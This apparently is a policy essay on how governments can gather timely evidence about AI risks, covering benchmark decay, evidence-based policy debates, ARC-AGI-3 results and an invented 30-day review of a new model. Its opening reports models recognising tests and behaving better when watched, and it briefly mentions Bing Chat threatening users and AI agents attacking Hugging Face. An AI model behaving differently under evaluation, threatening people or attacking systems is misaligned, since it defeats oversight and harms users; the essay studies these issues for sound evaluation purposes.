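Models can also detect when they are being tested. PulseAugur's summary of METR's review of the Opus 4.6 risk report lists this among METR's main concerns, because a model that behaves well only during tests will look safer than it is. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but their output also more often mentioned being tested. The lower attack rate alone can't show whether the newer models behave better or are better at detecting tests.

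Evaluators try to make tests resemble real work, as Souly and colleagues did by imitating a coding assistant's job inside an AI company. Evaluators also search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested and can report those runs separately. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 of 1,000 runs, or 2%. If it mentions a test in 600 runs and behaves well in all of them, it misbehaves in 5% of the other 400, which is probably closer to its rate in real work. This correction is incomplete because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

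Benchmarks also become less useful over time. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, and a model solves a problem if its fix passes automatic tests. Developers long used it to advertise their models' programming ability. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create the benchmark, said it was no longer useful, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

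These faults distort scores in opposite directions. Suppose the tests for 100 of the 500 problems reject correct fixes unless they match the original programmer's version. A model that solves every problem by its own methods would score 80%. A weaker model that had memorized the original fixes to those 100 problems and could solve only 330 of the other 400 would score 86%. An official comparing the two scores would choose the weaker model, and running the benchmark again would not reveal the mistake.

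Evaluators protect themselves by writing new problems, keeping them private and checking a sample of rejected answers by hand. They also retire benchmarks on which the best models score close to full marks, since these can no longer show improvement. METR noted that the benchmarks behind its Anthropic estimate were increasingly reaching that point. New tasks take months to write and check, so a team that starts when a developer hands over its model will have to rely on old ones.

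## Choosing a format for an AI policy decision

Even the fastest formats take time, so a government considering AI rules first has to decide whether to wait for research. People who work on AI policy disagree sharply about this.

### The case for a high standard of evidence

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most powerful AI models, and said that the state's approach had to rest on evidence and science. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, list Newsom among a varied group of politicians, investors and academics who want strong evidence before governments regulate AI. Members of the group give different reasons, but together the reasons make one argument:

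1. Regulation has costs. It can burden companies and keep useful products off the market, and governments find it hard to repeal.
2. A rule is worth its costs only if it prevents harm that would otherwise happen.
3. The harm that counts is what AI adds to the dangers of existing computer systems, which specialists call marginal risk.
4. Nobody has observed the worst harms that people predict, such as mass deaths, so there are no past cases for estimating how likely they are.
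5. Governments should therefore hold off on strict rules until there is good evidence of marginal risk.

Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, made the point about marginal risk, and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the one about past cases.

The argument works best against bans, which are expensive and hard to reverse. A rule that only requires companies to report accidents costs much less, so by the same reasoning it needs less evidence. The point about past cases applies only to some harms. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes several harms that are already happening, including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and criminals' use of AI in cyberattacks.

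### The reply that policy should produce evidence

Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence. But they argue that the existing evidence is lopsided, so a government that waits for evidence will neglect the risks researchers are least able to study.

Companies never publish some of the evidence. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, and it threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Other harms are hard to measure. Developers can train a model not to insult an ethnic group, but the model may still associate the group with worse jobs or traits in ways that simple tests miss. Rare disasters produce no evidence until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings.

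Industries have also used demands for proof to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and opponents of action on acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change later made similar arguments. These cases are a good reason to ask who benefits from waiting. But they don't show that waiting is usually a mistake, because all of them involve dangers that turned out to be real, and a fair test would include false alarms.

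Their strongest point is the distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with an AI system, and process rules, which limit how they do it. For food, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt a labeling rule sooner, because the label produces information.

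Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules and other measures that would produce evidence about AI, including registration of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government AI institute.

To the objection that 15 measures would burden developers, Casper's team replies that the largest companies have already promised to do much of this work. That answer is weaker for smaller companies, which made no such promises. Critics might also worry that the information would lead to stricter rules later. The reply to this is convincing, because advocates of evidence-based policy want lawmakers to change rules in response to what they learn.

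The two sides are closer than they first appear. One of the statements that Casper and colleagues criticize came from seventeen researchers, with Rishi Bommasani of Stanford as lead author. They wrote in a 2024 article that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Five of the seventeen had company ties that the article did not disclose.

In July 2025 all seventeen, with three others, published a longer proposal that did disclose such ties. They still want credible evidence of marginal risk, but they also want governments to help produce it faster by encouraging testing before release, requiring companies to tell the public more, tracking harms after release, and protecting outside researchers who probe models in good faith. They also suggest agreeing in advance on what a government will do if particular evidence appears, which people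 can do even if they disagree about whether a danger is coming.

When the UN panel released its report warning of evidence arriving too late, Secretary-General António Guterres said that "the cost of waiting is rising", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). But the report also counts more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, from laws to voluntary company promises, and finds that their real-world effects are rarely measured. A government that adopts a rule early and never checks the results will learn little about whether it works.

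### A simple model of speed and shelf life

An official deciding on a substantive rule may have to choose between a quick answer and a slower, better one. The choice depends on how likely the quick answer is to be wrong, how much damage a wrong answer would do, and how long any answer will stay true. The illustrative model below combines these factors, but nobody has fitted it to real decisions.

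Count the benefit of acting on a right answer as 1, and the harm of acting on a wrong one as L. If the chance of a wrong answer is e, the expected benefit is (1 − e) − eL. Suppose the answer takes D weeks to arrive and stays true for T weeks, counting from the day of the question. Officials can then use it for only part of that time, a share equal to 1 − D/T. Multiplying the two gives

Value = (1 − e − eL)(1 − D/T)

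An answer that takes longer than its shelf life has no value.

If a wrong answer does no harm beyond being useless (L = 0) and the shelf life is 26 weeks, a 5-week review with a 10% chance of being wrong scores 0.9 × 21/26, or 0.73. A 20-week review that is always right scores 6/26, or 0.23, because most of its shelf life has passed by the time it arrives.

| Shelf life | 5-week review, L = 0 | 5-week review, L = 3 | 20-week review |
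|---|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 52 weeks | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| 104 weeks | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 520 weeks | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.96 |

When errors do no harm, the quick review is better for any shelf life under 155 weeks, or about three years. When a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the quick review is better only if the shelf life is under about 43 weeks. For a shelf life of 26 weeks, the quick review is better until a wrong answer does about six times as much harm as a right one does good.

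The model is simplified. Any real review can be wrong, and measured error rates for rapid reviews vary widely by topic. Officials rarely know the shelf life of an answer in advance, and answers usually become less useful gradually instead of all at once. A fixed deadline can also matter more than anything in the formula, since a five-week review is useless to a minister who must decide in three weeks.

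The biggest omission is that a government can act on the quick review in week 5 and replace it with the slow one in week 20. With L = 0 and a shelf life of 26 weeks, doing both scores 0.75, barely more than the quick review alone, so the slow review is probably not worth paying for. With a shelf life of 520 weeks, doing both scores 0.99, compared with 0.89 for the quick review alone. This approach depends on the government being able to reverse its first decision, which is easier for a temporary condition on a product than for a factory closure.

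### A finding that lasted a few months

Tests of AI capabilities can become outdated very quickly. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests for AI, introduced a set of small puzzle games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People could solve all of the games, and the best AI models scored under 1%.

The test has two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted setup, the software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports GPT-6 Astra's results in both setups.

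| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best models at launch | Under 1% | No score |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | No score |
| July | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% | No score |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The May score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The July score and the 100% come from ARC Prize's table of results, and the 70.3% comes from ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quoted in a November blog post. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with the special setup (Faisal 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

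Suppose an official had asked on 27 March, the date of the launch paper, how well AI systems could learn unfamiliar tasks. A 5-week review would have arrived around 1 May, when the answer "under 1%" was still correct and would remain so for about ten weeks. A 20-week review would have arrived on 14 August, five weeks after GPT-5.6 made that answer wrong. By then another model, Claude Opus 5, had scored 30%.

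The wording of the finding also affected how long it stayed true. "The best models score under 1%" stayed true for at most 15 weeks. "AI systems do worse than people" stayed true for about 23 weeks, until GPT-6 Astra, in the adapted setup, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it was compared on. "Models do much worse on the standard setup than people do" was still true in November.

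A change of settings can also make a finding obsolete without a new model. In July, OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reported such a change. After GPT-6 Astra came out, people compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different setups. On the standard setup GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large rise. ARC Prize had published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on the day of the launch, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. An official who quotes any such score should give the date, the model and the setup.

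Even a perfect score has limited meaning for policy. ARC Prize notes that its games, unlike most of the real world, have fixed rules and clear goals, and it does not regard such a score as proof of human-level general intelligence.

### Findings that last longer

Findings about how companies and governments behave tend to outlast findings about particular models. Tobacco companies demanded more proof of harm in the 1960s, and fossil fuel interests did the same a generation later. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies' engineers not to describe a product's dangers in emails, because an opposing lawyer could use the emails in court. As long as companies face lawsuits, many will have this reason to write less down, whichever model they sell.

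These findings have exceptions too. Microsoft published no report on Bing Chat, but in 2026 OpenAI let outsiders examine its agents' attack on Hugging Face under restrictive terms. A careful official would conclude only that companies often disclose too little when nobody requires them to.

Officials can often choose a question whose answer will last longer. The answer to "Can the newest model break into a hospital's network?" may be out of date within months. The answer to "How long do hospitals take to fix a known security flaw?" will probably be much the same next year, and a government can act on it whichever model comes next. Officials may need both answers, but only the question about the model requires a fast team each time it is asked.

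### What transfers badly from health and environmental policy

A rapid review can only summarize studies that exist. Few AI papers answer a policy question, and fewer answer the same one, though there are many papers. The yearly number of papers in computing rose 72% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 26% in biomedicine (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025, *Reproducibility*). A review of whether outside audits reduce the harm AI does, for example, would find very little, since the United Nations panel considers evidence thin on how well any governance instrument works.

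AI researchers also lack some of the habits that make studies easy to combine. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams note that AI journals and conferences don't require researchers to register their hypotheses before an experiment, and that researchers seldom publish negative results. Medicine has serious problems too. An eight-year project tried to repeat 193 experiments from prominent cancer papers but managed only 50, and the effects in those were 85% smaller on average than in the original papers.

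AI research has an advantage over medical research because somebody testing a model doesn't need volunteers and can usually run the same test thousands of times. If a government finds no good studies on a question about a model's abilities, its own staff can sometimes run one within the deadline, as long as they have access to the model.

The next difficulty is getting access to evidence that AI developers hold. Drug companies also hold evidence that reviewers want, but a regulator can refuse to approve a drug until it sees the trials. The United Nations report notes that, apart from some legally required disclosures, government experts mostly receive the test data that AI developers choose to share. A review based on that data can follow every step of Cochrane's guidance and still be biased by what the developers left out. Reviewers can't fix this by searching more databases, but a legal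 requirement to disclose the data would help.

Reviewers in medicine can also pool trials because a death counts the same way in each one. AI researchers have few outcomes like that. Casper and colleagues cite a study which found that many benchmarks for how harmless a model is mostly measured how capable it was. Research on jobs has a similar problem. According to the United Nations report, employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or pay. An average of the two results would describe neither country. The difference may come from labor laws, the ages of the workers or how the researchers defined exposure.

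AI researchers also lack an agreed way to grade evidence. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) contrasts this with health, where reviewers use GRADE to rate how certain a finding is. The International AI Safety Report relies instead on its writers' judgment of a source's originality, impact and openness. Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to develop scientific consensus by borrowing from the IPCC. This might settle definitions and measures that many later reviews could share, but the IPCC's methods are too slow for urgent questions. NeurIPS also depends heavily on money from AI companies, though Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this.

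### Five decisions and a format for each

For each of five decisions a government might face, the table lists a format, a realistic deadline and the most important safeguards. The deadlines are judgments based on how long similar work has taken in other fields.

| Decision | Format | Deadline | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to ask for changes to a new model before its release | Rapid response brief based on model tests | 30 days | Test plan written beforehand, test setup stated, expiry date |
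| Whether to order a company to change its practices after an AI incident | Outside investigation, like an outbreak team's | First findings in days, full report in two months | Terms for access and redaction agreed before any incident, numbered versions |
| Whether to make companies report AI incidents | Rapid review of reporting rules in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity | Three months | Public protocol, search of government reports, no industry funding |
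| Whether to pay for retraining young workers | Living review | Six months, then every three months | Dated versions, results given by country, rule for when to stop |
| Whether several countries should adopt the same binding limits on the most capable models | Boundary organization that also publishes short briefs | Two years | Scientists and governments both oversee it, disagreements in writing, public declarations of interests |

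A team should start investigating an incident quickly because the evidence disappears. Staff forget details, and companies delete logs and retire models, as OpenAI did with the main model in its July incident. The team can take longer to explain the causes once it has copies of the records.

The question about incident reporting can wait three months because the answer depends mostly on institutions. Officials most need to know whether companies report honestly when a report could lead to a fine, and aviation and medicine have decades of experience with that. A policy clinic could compile the list of existing laws while the reviewers read the research.

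A living review suits retraining policy because the early evidence conflicts and new employment data arrive regularly. Ministers could fund a small program after the review's first version, then expand or close it as the evidence changes. A large program that employs thousands of trainers would be harder to adjust.

A slow format makes the most sense for binding limits shared by several countries, because governments that had no part in the research would probably reject the findings. A two-year study would still be faster than the IPCC's report on 1.5°C. The organization could gain time by studying questions that don't change with each model, such as how inspectors could check that a country was keeping to a limit, and leaving tests of current models to its briefs.

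### Thirty days to advise on a new model

Here is an invented example of the first decision in the table. On 1 February 2027, a developer gives a government early access to a new model, as the US framework allows companies to do. An official must advise the minister by 2 March, the 30th day, on whether to ask for changes before release.

The minister's office asks whether the model is safe. No team could answer that in a month, or perhaps at all, so the official and the minister's adviser spend two days narrowing the question to the danger that worries the minister most: "Would this model let people with little training carry out attacks on hospital networks that they can't carry out with the best model already available?" They include the comparison to focus on marginal risk, the risk this model adds to what already exists, because delaying it would protect nobody if anyone could already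 get the same help elsewhere.

They then write down what the minister will do after each possible result, and what the minister would do today without any test.

| Result | Advice |
|---|---|
| The new model completes fewer than 10 more tasks than the best available model | Ask for no changes |
| It completes at least 10 more tasks | Ask for stronger safeguards before release |
| It completes a full attack on a copy of a hospital network | Ask the developer to delay the release |

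The minister should set these thresholds, because they depend on how much risk the government will accept. The minister initially favors asking for no changes. The official records this view, as the staff of Uganda's rapid response service recorded officials' plans.

The team already has a test plan that outside experts reviewed the year before, and 50 private tasks that its staff have solved, so all are known to be possible. It could not meet the deadline without these. The official files a dated copy of the plan with the national audit office, since publishing the tasks would spoil them.

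| Dates | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–2 February | Agree on the question and the response to each result |
| 3–5 February | Adapt the test plan and check that the test computers are cut off from the internet |
| 8–17 February | Run both models, while one researcher looks for existing evidence |
| 18–19 February | Analyze the results in more than one way |
| 22–23 February | Get comments from an outside reviewer and the developer |
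| 24–26 February | Write and deliver the answer |

The team gives each model ten attempts at every task. It tests the new model with a simple standard setup and with the software that the developer recommends. The new model completes 17 of the 50 tasks in the standard setup and 24 in the recommended one. The best available model, in its own recommended setup, completes 10. Neither model completes the full attack.

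The official uses each model's higher score, because an attacker would use whatever worked best. The difference is 14 tasks, above the minister's threshold of 10. But with only 50 tasks, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 23, so the true difference could be below the threshold. The official therefore reports moderate confidence.

Meanwhile, the researcher has found two company reports on the model and no independent studies, as one would expect before a release. The official mentions the reports but doesn't count them as confirmation, because the developer wrote them.

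The outside reviewer has only two days, so the official asks the reviewer only about the team's departures from the plan, such as replacing three tasks that had leaked online. The developer may correct factual errors and mark confidential details, but it can't change the conclusion. The minister receives a one-page answer on 26 February.

| Item | Version 1.0, 26 February 2027 |
|---|---|
| Question | Would this model let people with little training carry out attacks on hospital networks that they can't carry out with the best model already available? |
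| Answer | Probably yes, for parts of an attack. The model did not complete a whole one. |
| Confidence | Moderate |
| Evidence | 24 of 50 tasks, compared with 10 for the best available model, in each developer's recommended setup with ten attempts per task |
| Not tested | The final safeguards, and how well untrained people do with the model's help |
| Advice under the agreed rules | Ask for stronger safeguards before release |
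| Expires | 2 August 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the model, its software or its safeguards |

The expiry date is 26 weeks after the question, a guess based on how quickly developers replace their models. The line on what the team did not test matters as much as the score, because the tests measured what the model can do alone, and a person with little training might get more or less out of it.

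The developer delivers its final safeguards on the same day. The team tests them over the weekend with 100 malicious requests, ten tries each, and 8 get through. On 1 March the official issues version 1.1, which adds this result and names the kinds of request that worked. The advice stays the same, but the minister can now ask the developer to fix a specific problem. The developer fixes it and releases the model later that week.

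In April the developer adds a feature that lets the model keep its reasoning between sessions. The official's answer has expired, although the model is the same. The team reruns the same tasks in only three days because it kept the test computers and the analysis code. The model completes 33 tasks and, for the first time, the full attack. On 20 April the official issues version 2.0, with a new number because the advice has changed and a note at the top explaining what changed and why. The rule about delaying a release no longer applies because the model is already public, so the official advises asking the developer to withdraw the feature until its safeguards can stop such attacks.

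The government publishes a summary of each version and keeps the older ones online. The summaries leave out the tasks and the methods that worked, which could help attackers, but a committee of legislators can read the full version in private. The minister's original plan goes into the record next to the final decision. A separate team can later check the April answer with more tasks and with volunteers who have no hacking experience. If the team reaches a different conclusion, the official will know how to improve the test plan before the next model arrives.
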